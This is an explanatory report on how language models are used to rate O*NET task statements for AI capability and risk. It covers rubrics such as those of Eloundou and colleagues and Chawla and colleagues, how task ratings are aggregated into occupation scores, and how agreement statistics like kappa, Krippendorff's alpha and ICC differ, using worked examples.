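# Language models as raters of task-level AI capability and risk

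## What does it mean to rate a task for capability and risk, and why ask a language model?

A task-level rating is a score that a person or a language model gives to a short description of a piece of work. The score may represent how much of the work an AI system could do or speed up (a capability rating), or how likely and how severe the harm would be if someone used AI for it (a risk rating). Researchers average these scores over the tasks in an occupation, and then over the occupations in an economy, to get figures about jobs. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known figures, estimating that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of US workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%. Those estimates are based on thousands of ratings of one-sentence task descriptions, some made by people and the rest by a language model.

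### O*NET and its units

The descriptions usually come from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a US government database of 1,016 occupations. Its most detailed unit is the task statement, a sentence that belongs to one occupation, such as "Calculate valve areas from blood flow velocity measurements" for cardiologists. O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026) gives a count of 18,796 task statements for release 30.2, and its *Task Statements*, updated for release 31.0, gives 18,838. For most occupations, people who hold the job also rate each task's relevance, importance and frequency. A task is "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its mean importance is at least 3 on a five-point scale, and "supplemental" otherwise. These ratings don't cover AI, so anyone studying AI has to add their own.

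The 2,087 Detailed Work Activities are broader than the task statements. Each covers several of them, often in different occupations. Rating activities is much less work than rating tasks, since there are about nine times fewer of them, but a single activity can cover very different work. Eloundou and colleagues point out that "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a gambling cage worker, who cashes cheques for patrons across a counter, and an online merchant, who e-mails customers to confirm a shipment. A single score for what a language model could do in this activity has to be wrong for at least one of them.

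Task statements are more specific, but they leave out the work setting and the worker's colleagues, and they rarely describe what separates good work from bad. Eloundou and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether occupations can be broken down entirely into tasks, and that their analysis would largely fail if they cannot. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) argue more strongly that a list of tasks misses tacit knowledge, relationships and the order in which work flows from one task to the next.

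### Three things a model may be asked

O*NET lists prescribing medication, such as antihistamines and antibiotics, as a task for allergists. A researcher can give a language model that description alone and ask it to predict whether an AI system could do the task or save the doctor time. The model returns its prediction as a label, and no AI system attempts the task.

The researcher can also ask how likely a bad prescription would be if clinics used AI to prescribe, and how much harm it would do. This risk rating need not rise or fall with the capability rating, because an AI system may be good at a task but make rare errors that are grave. The risk depends on the patient, who checks the prescription and whether anyone catches a mistake in time, none of which is in the task statement.

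The researcher can instead give the model a prescription that an AI system wrote for a particular patient and ask whether it is acceptable. The model then grades an output rather than predicting one, and a physician can inspect the same prescription and disagree.

Evidence from finished work can differ greatly from evidence from descriptions. Lund and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, for which Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had AI agents attempt real remote-work projects. At publication, the best agents completed 2.5% of the sampled tasks acceptably. That figure measures what agents produced in 2025, whereas a capability rating is a guess at such results. This report is mainly about the two kinds of prediction, and it covers grading where grading directly tests a model's judgement.

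Capability can be defined in more than one way. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, distinguish *exposure*, the time AI saves a worker who still does the task, from *delegability*, whether the worker could hand the task over. A radiologist may write a report faster with a model but still have to read the images and sign. A model that could only chat was little help in reconciling a bank statement against a ledger, but an agent with access to both systems can finish the job. Adoption, or what people actually do with AI, is a third quantity, and it depends on prices, regulation and habit as well as capability.

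The distinction between exposure and delegability matters less in occupation-level data than these examples suggest. Across occupations, the delegability scores of Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño correlate at 0.93 with the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. For a single task, it still helps to know which of the two a rater was scoring.

### How the method began

Most indices of this kind built before 2023 relied on human judgement at some stage. Frey and Osborne (2017) started from 70 occupations labelled by hand and used a statistical classifier to extend the labels to 702. Felten and colleagues linked areas of AI progress to the 52 abilities in O*NET. Crowd workers supplied the links, according to *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (Espinal Maya, 2026). Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) wrote a rubric for scoring work by its "suitability for machine learning". Webb (2020)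 is the exception, since he used an algorithm to measure the overlap between the text of patents and task descriptions.

Eloundou and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, adopted the rubric approach and added a language model as a rater. Their paper appeared as a preprint in March 2023 and in *Science* in 2024. Human annotators and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, each applied nearly the same rubric to O*NET. Raters had to imagine a worker of average expertise with a laptop and a text-only language model that could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing of the past year unless the worker supplied it. They judged whether the model would cut the time for the task by at least half at equal quality, meaning that whoever received the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

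| Label | When a rater should give it | Example in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | The model cannot halve the time at equal quality, or the task needs a great deal of human interaction | Adjusting, cleaning or repairing equipment after an inspection |
| E1, direct exposure | The model alone, through a chat interface, can halve the time | Applying theoretical expertise to create new technology |
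| E2, exposure through software | The model alone may not, but software that someone could build on it would | Negotiating purchases; prescribing medication |

A fourth label, E3, marked tasks that needed image capabilities, and the team merged it into E2 for the analysis. They call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary, but chose it because annotators could interpret it easily and set it high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates.

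Eloundou and colleagues labelled the activities that plainly called for physical work. Contractors who had reviewed the outputs of earlier GPT models for OpenAI's alignment work labelled the remaining activities and a subset of the tasks. The annotators were not a cross-section of the workforce. They were familiar with language models but knew very little about most of the occupations. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that good labels would require people who do the jobs or know them in depth.

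The human raters and GPT-4 also rated different things. The humans mostly rated Detailed Work Activities, usually without knowing which occupations these came from, and the team then applied those labels to the corresponding tasks. GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks in the then-current release and was given the occupation for each.

On this basis, the two sides gave the same one of the three labels to 65.6% of tasks. Merging the labels into two groups raised agreement to 80.8% on whether the chat model alone is enough (E1 against the rest) and 82.1% on whether there is any exposure at all (E0 against the rest). The 80.8% is less impressive because both sides used E1 for only about one task in seven, and two raters who assigned labels at those rates without reading the tasks would agree about 75% of the time. The team had also adjusted GPT-4's version of the rubric to bring its labels closer to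 a set of human labels, so the agreement is partly by design.

The coarser unit used for the human labels probably doesn't explain most of the remaining disagreement. The team tried an aggregation that favoured agreement, taking a human label that matched GPT-4's wherever one existed, and the overall figure stayed about the same.

Their informal review of where people and the model disagreed is more informative. Disagreements clustered around meetings and negotiations, where AI would help only if several people changed their habits; decisions and counselling, where rules or norms call for a human; and work such as making reservations, which older software already automates. In all of these, the raters could agree completely about what the model can do and still disagree about what should count as exposure.

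The 2023 labels are now out of date, because they record what raters thought of an imagined system that could not browse the web or see images. The index of Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño instead uses the publicly available agent of October 2026 as its reference technology, which runs code, browses, handles files and operates a computer. Yet Lund and colleagues find that policy analyses in 2026 still use the 2023 scores, often without the limitations that the original authors stated.

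### The appeal, and the missing answer key

Language models are attractive as raters because they are cheap and fast. Espinal Maya had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, score all 18,796 task statements, and reports that this cost about $5 and took six hours, whereas O*NET's own surveys take months of panel work. The cost is self-reported and doesn't include checking whether the scores are any good, but the model would still be cheap at a hundred times that figure.

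The low cost of model ratings lets researchers cover more tasks. In Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's index, two models rated every task statement, while the blind human rating covered 300. Low cost also lets researchers repeat the ratings in a way they can't with a human panel, since the contractors of 2023 can't be brought back in the same state of mind. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño froze their rubric in advance and released the prompts and raw outputs, so another researcher can run the same procedure again or use it with a newer model.

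O*NET itself now includes ratings made with the help of a language model. *Using a Hybrid Artificial Intelligence-Expert Method to Develop Work Style Ratings* (Putka, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of a language model and expert judgement to rate 21 work styles (traits such as innovation or intellectual curiosity) for 891 occupations. The database now marks these ratings "AI/Expert". They concern the worker rather than AI capability, but they show that O*NET's developers trust the general method when experts are involved.

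What all these projects lack is an answer key. Espinal Maya writes the problem as an equation:

observed score = true value + error

The researcher sees only the left-hand side. For most task ratings, nobody can look up the true value for a sample of items and subtract to find the error, as they can in many other labelling jobs. A time trial, with some workers using AI and others not, would settle whether a task deserves E1, but only for that task, one model and one group of workers, and there are more than 18,000 tasks. Many E2 labels cannot be tested even this way, because they refer to software that nobody has built yet. Risk ratings have the added difficulty that serious harm may be rare and slow to appear.

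The rubric's own examples show how much room this leaves for disagreement. It gives E1 to computer scientists who apply theoretical expertise to create new technology, on the ground that the model could have learned the theory in training. A working computer scientist in 2023 might well have objected that a lack of theory was never what slowed the work down, and no record existed that would have settled the argument.

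Reliability and validity therefore need to be distinguished. *Reliability* is how consistent a rating stays when the run, the prompt or the rater changes. *Validity* is how well the rating measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that reads 73 kg every morning for a person who weighs 70 kg is reliable but not valid. Weighing again will not reveal the error, and neither will a second scale from the same faulty batch. The scale can still be used to find which of two people is heavier, but not what either of them weighs.

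Most of the figures that Eloundou and colleagues report for their raters bear on reliability. GPT-4 gave the same label to 76.0% of tasks under two slightly different prompts, which measures one rater's consistency with itself. The 65.6% agreement between people and GPT-4 compares two different raters. It would be evidence of validity if the human labels were known to be right, but Eloundou and colleagues write that none of their sets of labels should count as the definitive truth relative to the others.

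The evidence for validity then has to be indirect. Espinal Maya names three sources: whether the scores correlate with other measures of related things, whether they predict outcomes that theory says they should, and whether experts find the ranking sensible. On the first, his scores correlate at 0.85 with GPT-4's exposure ratings from 2023 across 207 occupations. He reads this as strong support, and it does rule out scores that are mostly noise. But both sets of scores came from language models reading O*NET task statements. If the same wording misled both models, the correlation could be as high as if both had judged the work correctly.

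## How does a model's rating become a score for a task or an occupation?

To turn models' ratings into a score for an occupation, researchers choose the question, the scale, a rule for combining ratings when models disagree, and a set of weights for combining tasks. Each choice can change the final score. *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains* (Chawla, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a useful example because its pipeline produces a capability rating and a risk rating for the same tasks. The "doubly jagged frontier" is their claim that AI's usefulness is uneven because both what it can do and the harm it may cause vary from task to task.

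### The prompt

The team used all 609 task statements that O*NET lists for its 27 computer occupations, which range from web developers to penetration testers, who attack systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses. Six models rated every task: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3-80B. The prompt compares an expert working with a language model to the same expert working alone.

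The model rates a task in three steps. It first decides whether the task is safety-critical, meaning that an error or an attacker could cause significant harm to a person, an organisation or society. If it is, the model estimates how much using AI adds to the risk. Finally, the model estimates how much time or money an expert working with the AI would save while keeping the work at expert quality, after counting the effort the expert spends finding and fixing the AI's mistakes. This net saving is called the *reward*.

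Both ratings run from 0 to 5, and the model must give reasons for each. A reward of 0 means no saving, 2 or less means a low saving, 3 means a moderate saving, and 4 or more means a high saving. A risk of 0 means the task is not safety-critical, 2 or less means an expert can easily detect or fix the problem, 3 means the risk is moderate, and 4 or more means the risk is high and hard to detect.

The risk scale is less clear than the reward scale. Chawla and colleagues define risk as the added likelihood and severity of harm, but their descriptions of the levels are mostly about detection. Suppose an error would be ruinous if it got through, but any competent reviewer would spot it. Two models could agree about the task and still reasonably rate it 2 and 4 because they interpret the rubric differently.

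The model must also say which of six kinds of risk apply:

- discrimination, or worse treatment of some groups than others
- toxicity, such as abusive or dangerous content
- privacy, including leaks of personal or confidential data
- security, meaning weaknesses in the AI system or its tools that an attacker can exploit
- misinformation, or false output that people then act on
- malicious actors and misuse, which covers fraud, malware, weapons and propaganda

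The prompt ends with four worked examples. The team drew them from outside the computer occupations so that none would give away the answer to a task in the study.

| Example in the prompt | Risk | Reward | Main reason for the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians: extend mathematical knowledge | 0 | 2 | Saves about 5–10% of a long project |
| Pharmacists: advise on drug interactions and dosage | 5 | 3 | Helps with drafting and summaries, not clinical judgement |
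| Human resources managers: recruit and select staff | 3 | 4 | Saves about 5–15 hours per hire |
| Claims adjusters: review records to determine liability | 4 | 4 | Saves about half an hour to three hours per complex claim |

None of the four examples has a risk of 1 or 2, so the models have no example of a small but real risk. The three examples with any risk all list the same five categories, omitting only toxicity. This may have led the models to flag categories more readily. A majority of the models flagged "malicious actors and misuse" for 77% of medium-risk tasks, which include a good deal of ordinary software testing and database work. But the models did not simply copy the examples, since at every level of risk a majority flagged discrimination for fewer than a fifth of tasks.

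Another weakness is that the prompt tells each model to rely on its own knowledge of what the best current systems can do. The six models have different training data, so each may base its ratings on different "current" systems. The team also tuned the prompt to raise agreement among the six, which affects how much evidence their agreement provides.

### From six ratings to one occupation

The first calculation is a plain average. For each task, the team adds up the six risk ratings and divides by six, and does the same for reward:

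mean task risk = (sum of the six risk ratings) ÷ 6

The next step decides how much each task counts within its occupation. O*NET's surveys provide three figures for this: importance on a scale from 1 to 5, relevance as a percentage, and frequency in seven categories from yearly or less to hourly or more. The scales differ, so the team first converts each figure to a number between 0 and 1 and then multiplies the three:

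normalised value = (value − lowest on the scale) ÷ (highest − lowest)

task weight = normalised importance × normalised relevance × normalised frequency

The occupation's score is the weighted mean of its tasks:

occupation risk = sum of (task weight × mean task risk) ÷ sum of task weights

The reward formula is identical. O*NET had no weights for four of the 27 occupations, and there the team used approximations.

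In an invented example, the systems administrator of a small company has three tasks. The six models give the third task, restoring systems after an attack, risk ratings of 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5, so the mean is 27/6 = 4.5. The other means in the table are calculated the same way.

| Task | Importance | Relevance | Frequency | Weight | Mean reward | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer staff questions about software | 4 | 80% | 5.5 | 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.45 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
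| Write reports on system use | 3 | 60% | 4 | 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.15 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Restore systems after an attack | 5 | 60% | 2 | 1.00 × 0.60 × 0.17 = 0.10 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

The weights add up to 0.70. The occupation's risk is (0.45 × 2.0 + 0.15 × 1.5 + 0.10 × 4.5) ÷ 0.70 = 2.25, and its reward is (0.45 × 4.0 + 0.15 × 4.5 + 0.10 × 2.0) ÷ 0.70 = 3.82. Reward exceeds risk by 1.57, so AI looks well worth using in this job.

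Restoring systems after an attack is the most dangerous task and has the highest possible importance, but it gets only 14% of the weight because it happens rarely. If frequency is left out of the formula, the job's risk score rises to 2.90, its reward score falls to 3.30, and the gap between them shrinks from 1.57 to 0.40. There is a good case for including frequency in the reward score, since savings on a daily task add up over a year. The case is weaker for risk, because a rare task can account for most of the harm in a job. Under this formula, a task at the bottom of the frequency scale has a weight of zero, whatever its risk.

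Chawla and colleagues defend the linear average by arguing that anything more elaborate would need assumptions about how tasks depend on each other in a particular workplace. They call it an optimistic baseline because one badly failed task may spoil the work that depends on it. I think they are right that the formula errs toward optimism, but the size of the error is unknown.

### The results for 27 occupations

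Chawla and colleagues report reward scores for occupations from 2.70 to 4.13, although the lowest in their full table is 2.91, for digital forensics analysts. Risk scores vary much more, from 1.50 for video game designers to 4.16 for information security engineers. The selection below also gives, in brackets, the standard deviation across the six models, which measures how much their scores differ.

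| Occupation | Reward | Risk | Reward minus risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information security engineers | 3.46 (0.36) | 4.16 (0.51) | −0.70 |
| Penetration testers | 3.56 (0.27) | 3.85 (0.61) | −0.29 |
| Health informatics specialists | 3.71 (0.24) | 3.58 (0.49) | 0.13 |
| Document management specialists | 3.74 (0.15) | 2.69 (0.68) | 1.05 |
| Web developers | 3.94 (0.22) | 2.55 (0.74) | 1.39 |
| Video game designers | 3.91 (0.16) | 1.50 (0.72) | 2.41 |

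Health informatics and document management have almost the same reward, but their risks differ by 0.89. An index of capability alone would give them almost the same score. The team also ran the pipeline on 108 healthcare and legal occupations, and risk exceeded reward in 99 of them. Judges had one of the widest gaps, with a reward of 1.81 and a risk of 4.63.

Of the 609 tasks, 74 were high-risk, with a mean of 4 or more, 461 were medium-risk, with a mean between 2 and 4, and 74 were low-risk. Most of the high-risk tasks involve security testing or putting security measures in place. Only eight tasks had a low reward, including loading computer tapes and printer paper. The team calls the 233 tasks with high reward and medium risk the "sweet spot" for experts working with AI. Six human reviewers agreed with most of the scores they were shown, but they saw the scores before giving their own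 verdicts.

The last column of the table needs more caution than the other two because it subtracts risk from reward. Reward stands for time or money and risk for harm, and the rubric doesn't establish that a point of one is worth a point of the other. Subtraction also counts part of the same problem twice, since errors that are hard to detect raise the risk rating and also lower the reward, because the expert has to spend longer checking. Capping the reward of high-risk tasks would avoid the subtraction but would require choosing a threshold.

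The team checked whether disagreement between models could overturn the finding that risk exceeds reward in the four riskiest security occupations. Risk stayed higher in all four after they added one standard deviation to the reward. But the models differ more on risk than on reward, so subtracting one standard deviation from the risk is a harsher check. For penetration testers, this lowers the risk to 3.24, below the reward of 3.56. The risk for information security engineers falls to 3.65 but remains above the reward of 3.46.

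### What an average hides

Suppose six models rate the risk of three tasks as follows.

| Six ratings | Mean | Majority | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 5, 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3 | none | 1 | 5 |

The mean puts all three tasks at medium risk. In the last row, however, no model rated the risk as medium. Half rated it as almost none and half as the maximum. Someone deciding whether to use AI for that task would want to know why the ratings split, but the mean doesn't show that they did. The majority rule separates the first two tasks but leaves out the two ratings of grave danger for the second.

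Taking the lowest of the models' ratings is cautious for capability, because it credits AI only with what every rating supports. For risk, the lowest rating may understate the danger, so a panel that scores both would need to take the highest rating for risk to be cautious.

Averaging can also change which side of a cut-off a task falls on. If five models rate a task's risk at 4 and a sixth rates it at 3, the mean is 3.83, which is medium-risk under Chawla and colleagues' thresholds. A majority rule would make the task high-risk, because five of the six models rated it high. The count of 74 high-risk tasks therefore depends on the choice to average as well as on the models' ratings.

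In one of their cases, the average hides a split. "Perform data backups and disaster recovery operations", a task for network administrators, has a mean risk of 3.17, or 19 points in total across the six models. Most of the models cited wrong configurations and subtle errors that a reviewer might miss. Qwen's reasoning was that backups are deterministic and a human approves the AI's suggestions, so the added risk is small. If Qwen gave the task a 1, for instance, the other five averaged 3.6. Averaging can't settle this disagreement because it is about how the AI would be used, which the task statement doesn't specify.

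The score also depends on which models are on the panel. Over all 609 tasks, Gemini's average risk rating was 3.63 and Qwen's was 2.22. Replacing Gemini with a second model with the same average as Qwen would lower the panel's average by about 0.24 points.

### Levels, barriers and the lower score

The Agent Delegability Index of Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño differs at nearly every step. Its rubric grades delegability at four levels:

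| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L0, no meaningful role | The agent can neither do nor noticeably speed up any substantial part of the task |
| L1, augmentation | A human does the task, with the AI helping step by step |
| L2, partial delegation | The agent completes substantial parts alone, but a human must do an essential step or review the work |
| L3, full delegation | The agent completes the whole task, and the human only assigns it and accepts the result |

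Besides the level, the model records whether any of four barriers applies, which lets readers see why a task scored as it did. A physical barrier means that the task needs a body. Accountability means that law, a licence or liability requires a human to do the work or sign it. Trust means that the task depends on care or persuasion in person. Access means that the agent could not normally reach the systems or places involved. In elementary occupations such as labouring, the physical barrier applies to 94% of the task weight, while for managers the most common barrier is access, at 74%.

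The prompt contains no worked examples, so that no task can serve as an anchor for another. Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, each rate one task per call. Sending 25 tasks at once would have been cheaper, but in a pilot the agreement between batched and single ratings was 0.60 for Sonnet and 0.56 for Haiku, below the required 0.80. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

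The study's registered rule for combining the models' ratings was to take the most common level, or the lower level in a tie. With only two raters, every disagreement is a tie, so a task received the lower rating whenever they disagreed. They disagreed on 32.5% of tasks.

The occupation score is the share of total task weight in tasks rated L2 or above, not the mean level. Each task's weight is its importance times its frequency, without relevance and without shifting each scale to start at zero. In the invented occupation above, the weights would be 22, 12 and 10, which would give the rare recovery task 23% of the total instead of 14%.

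Suppose a strict model and a lenient one rate the same three tasks. Both rate the reports L2 and the recovery work L1, but the strict model rates answering staff questions L1 and the lenient one rates it L2. Under the lower-level rule, only the reports count as delegable, and the occupation scores 12 ÷ 44, or 27%. Under a higher-level rule, staff questions count too, and it scores 34 ÷ 44, or 77%. A one-level disagreement on one task changes the score by 50 percentage points because the cut-off counts a task in full at L2 and not at all at L1.

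The same thing happens in the real index, on a smaller scale. Weighted by employment in 146 countries, 35.3% of task time is at least partly delegable according to Sonnet, and 51.4% according to Haiku. The combined figure is 35.2%, so adding Haiku lowered Sonnet's figure by only 0.1 percentage points. These figures imply that taking the higher level instead would have given about 51.5%. The rule was chosen before the ratings were seen, which protects against picking a convenient answer but does not make 35.2% more accurate than 51.5%.

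### Asking for probabilities

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, avoid forcing each model to choose a single level. They start from a British survey that asks workers about 44 general activities, such as solving problems or writing long documents, and have nine models rate each activity in each of 25 occupational groups. The levels are close to the E0 to E3 of Eloundou and colleagues, but the required time saving is 25% rather than 50%. Each model spreads a probability of 1 over the four levels. The score then counts direct exposure (E1) in full and exposure through software (E2) or images (E3) at half:

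score = P(E1) + 0.5 × [P(E2) + P(E3)]

Suppose one model gives an activity probabilities of 0.40 for E0, 0.30 for E1, 0.25 for E2 and 0.05 for E3. Its score is 0.30 + 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.05) = 0.45. A second model gives 0.30 for E0 and 0.40 for E1, with the same values for E2 and E3, so its score is 0.55. If each model gave only its most likely label, the first would answer E0 and the second E1, and the scores would be 0 and 1 even though the two models nearly agree.

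Henseke and colleagues chose this format because a broad activity contains parts that AI can help with and parts that it cannot. A probability of 0.30 for E1 could mean that AI would speed up 30% of the work, or that the model is 30% confident that AI would speed up the activity as a whole. The prompt is worded to elicit the model's confidence, but the justification for the format is closer to measuring a share of the work.

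Whether the model assigns single labels or probabilities has a large effect on the order of activities. When Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned single labels using the original rubric, the resulting order correlated at only 0.57 with the order from its probabilities. Rewording the probability prompt or removing its examples left the correlation at 0.80 or higher. The correlation is lower with single labels partly because a three-value score produces many ties.

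To get from activities to jobs, the team uses each worker's own account of how important an activity is, from 1 for essential to 0 for not at all important:

job score = sum of (importance × activity score) ÷ sum of importance

A job might have two activities that score 0.45 and 0.10. A worker who calls the first essential (an importance of 1) and gives the second an importance of 0.5 has a job score of (0.45 + 0.05) ÷ 1.5 = 0.33. A colleague with the opposite priorities scores 0.22. An O*NET-based index would give both the same score because it has one set of weights per occupation. The drawback of using workers' own weights is that the 44 activities account for only about a third of working hours, and the formula treats the rest as if it were similar.

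Henseke and colleagues also build a separate version of the index from each of the nine models, repeat every analysis with each version, and report the range next to any pooled figure. The share of British jobs that score above 0.5 runs from under 0.1% with one model to 38% with another. If they had averaged the ratings first, they would have had only a single share to publish, and readers could not have seen how much it depended on the choice of model.

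## What does agreement between raters measure?

Two models can rank occupations in the same order and still disagree on every occupation's score. Whether they count as agreeing depends on which of at least half a dozen statistics researchers use. The same ratings can get 1.00 on one statistic and less than zero on another, so readers need to know which statistic produced an "agreement of 0.8".

### The statistics on one small table

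In an invented example, three models rate six of an office clerk's tasks on a scale from 0 (AI saves no time) to 5 (AI saves nearly all of it).

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move filing cabinets | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Greet visitors | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Book meeting rooms | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Keep the list of supplies | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Take minutes | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Draft routine letters | 4 | 4 | 5 |

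Models A and B give the same score to four tasks and differ by one point on the other two. Model C scores every task one point higher than Model A does.

*Exact agreement* is the share of tasks to which two raters give the same score. It is 4/6, or 67%, for A and B, and 0% for A and C. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't account for matches that happen by chance, and it treats a one-point difference the same as a five-point difference.

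*Cohen's kappa* corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would match if each kept its own mix of scores but assigned them to tasks at random. A and B each give a 0 to one task in six, so the probability that both give a 0 to the same task by chance is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. Adding up the same product for every score gives 8/36, or 0.22. Kappa for A and B is therefore (0.67 − 0.22) ÷ (1 − 0.22) = 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value, such as the −0.20 for A and C, means agreement worse than chance.

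*Quadratic-weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses. The penalty grows with the square of the distance, so a miss of one point costs 1 and a miss of two points costs 4:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed mean squared difference ÷ mean squared difference expected by chance)

For raters A and B, the observed disagreement is 2/6 = 0.33. Assigning their scores to tasks at random would give an expected disagreement of 3.33, so their weighted kappa is 1 − 0.33/3.33 = 0.90. A and C differ by one point on every task, so their observed disagreement is 1. The disagreement expected by chance is 4.33, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.77.

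*Krippendorff's alpha* has the same form:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing, and the researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. With squared differences, it differs from weighted kappa only in that it pools all the raters' scores before calculating the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 0.91 for models A and B, 0.76 for A and C, and 0.83 for all three together.

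*Spearman correlation* ignores the scores and compares the order. Each rater's scores become ranks, with tied tasks sharing the average of their places:

Spearman = covariance of the two sets of ranks ÷ product of their standard deviations

The rank correlation is 0.93 for A and B. For A and C it is exactly 1, because adding a point to every score leaves the order unchanged.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) starts by splitting the variance of the ratings into three parts: differences between tasks, differences between the raters' average scores, and whatever is left over. It has two common forms:

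consistency ICC = task variance ÷ (task variance + leftover variance)

absolute-agreement ICC = task variance ÷ (task variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

For A and C, the task variance is 2.0. Their average scores are 2 and 3, so the rater variance is 0.5. The residual variance is zero because the gap between their scores is the same on every task. The consistency ICC is therefore 2.0/2.0 = 1, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 2.0/(2.0 + 0.5) = 0.80. For A and B, the task, rater and residual variances are 1.80, 0.03 and 0.13, which give a consistency ICC of 0.93 and an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.92.

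| Statistic | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 67% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.57 | −0.20 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| ICC, consistency | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.92 | 0.80 |

Whether A and C agree well enough depends on what the ratings are for. Both identify the same three tasks as most open to AI, so a researcher who only wants those tasks could use either rater. For a researcher who wants to publish the share of tasks rated 3 or higher, the choice matters, because that share is 33% for A and 67% for C. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* draws the same distinction for ratings of attractiveness. Consistency is enough to pick out the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but selecting every face above a fixed score requires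 absolute agreement. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both forms of the ICC, since a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value indicates that the raters differ systematically.

The 0.77 for A and C also shows how weighted statistics can mislead. The two models never give the same score, but a reader could easily take 0.77 to mean that they usually do. Researchers often call values of that size "substantial" agreement, although James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, that the cut-offs for such labels are not universally accepted. Real panels show a milder version of this problem. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual ability, three language models graded answers on a five-point scale with an alpha of 0.82. They gave the same grade 59% of the time and came within a point of each other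 92% of the time.

### When nearly every task gets the same label

Suppose two models each mark 5 tasks out of 100 as high-risk, with only one task in common. They agree on that task and on the 91 that neither marked, so exact agreement is 92%. But two raters who each marked 5 tasks at random would agree on 90.5% of the 100 tasks on average (0.05² + 0.95²). Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or 0.16.

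Two raters can agree on most items and still have a low kappa if most of their ratings fall in one category. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. The ratings in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, include an extreme case in which two annotators gave the top score to every item on one scale. Their exact agreement was perfect, but the statistics that depend on variance were undefined because the scores didn't vary.

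One response is to drop kappa, as *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) does for deliberately skewed labels. It instead reports raw agreement, PABAK (prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa) and Gwet's AC1. With two labels, PABAK sets chance agreement at 50%, however often the raters use each one. AC1's estimate of chance agreement falls as the labels become more skewed, and is 9.5% in the invented example. For the 100 pairs of labels in that example, kappa is 0.16, PABAK is 0.84 and AC1 is 0.91.

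The alternatives suit a researcher who only needs to show that two raters seldom conflict. They are a poor choice for risk ratings, where the rare label is what matters. The two models marked nine tasks between them but agreed on only one, and a kappa of 0.16 reflects that much better than an AC1 of 0.91. Reporting several figures together is a sensible compromise. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa for each pair of models, and raw agreement.

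Skewed labels also affect the best-known comparison between people and a model. Eloundou and colleagues found 80.8% agreement on whether a chat model alone is enough, but chance would produce about 75%, so kappa is only about 0.2.

A low kappa can also come from two raters using the labels at different rates. Yin and colleagues (2026) gave the 2023 rubric to three newer models, in a replication cited by Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*. Kappa between Gemini and Claude was 0.36. Average exposure varied by a factor of 3.6 across the models, so some of that disagreement probably comes from how readily each model assigned the labels, and the rest from which tasks it assigned them to.

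### What to publish

*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reviews 24 papers that use models as judges and offers a checklist based on the gaps it found. The first item is to name the type of scale before naming any statistic, because a statistic that is informative on one scale can be redundant on another.

For yes/no labels, Spearman's, Pearson's and Kendall's correlations and two other coefficients are all the same number, so reporting several of them adds no evidence. In one example, a person and a model both label 40 items "yes" and 30 items "no". The person alone labels another 10 "yes", and the model alone labels another 20 "yes". The five coefficients are all 0.41, and kappa is 0.40. Kappa is slightly lower because the model labels 60 items "yes" and the person labels 50, and a wider gap between those rates would lower it further.

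Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting raw agreement, kappa and at most one of the five coefficients, along with the full table of counts. The counts matter because swapping the 10 and the 20 would make the model stricter than the person instead of more lenient, without changing any of the other statistics.

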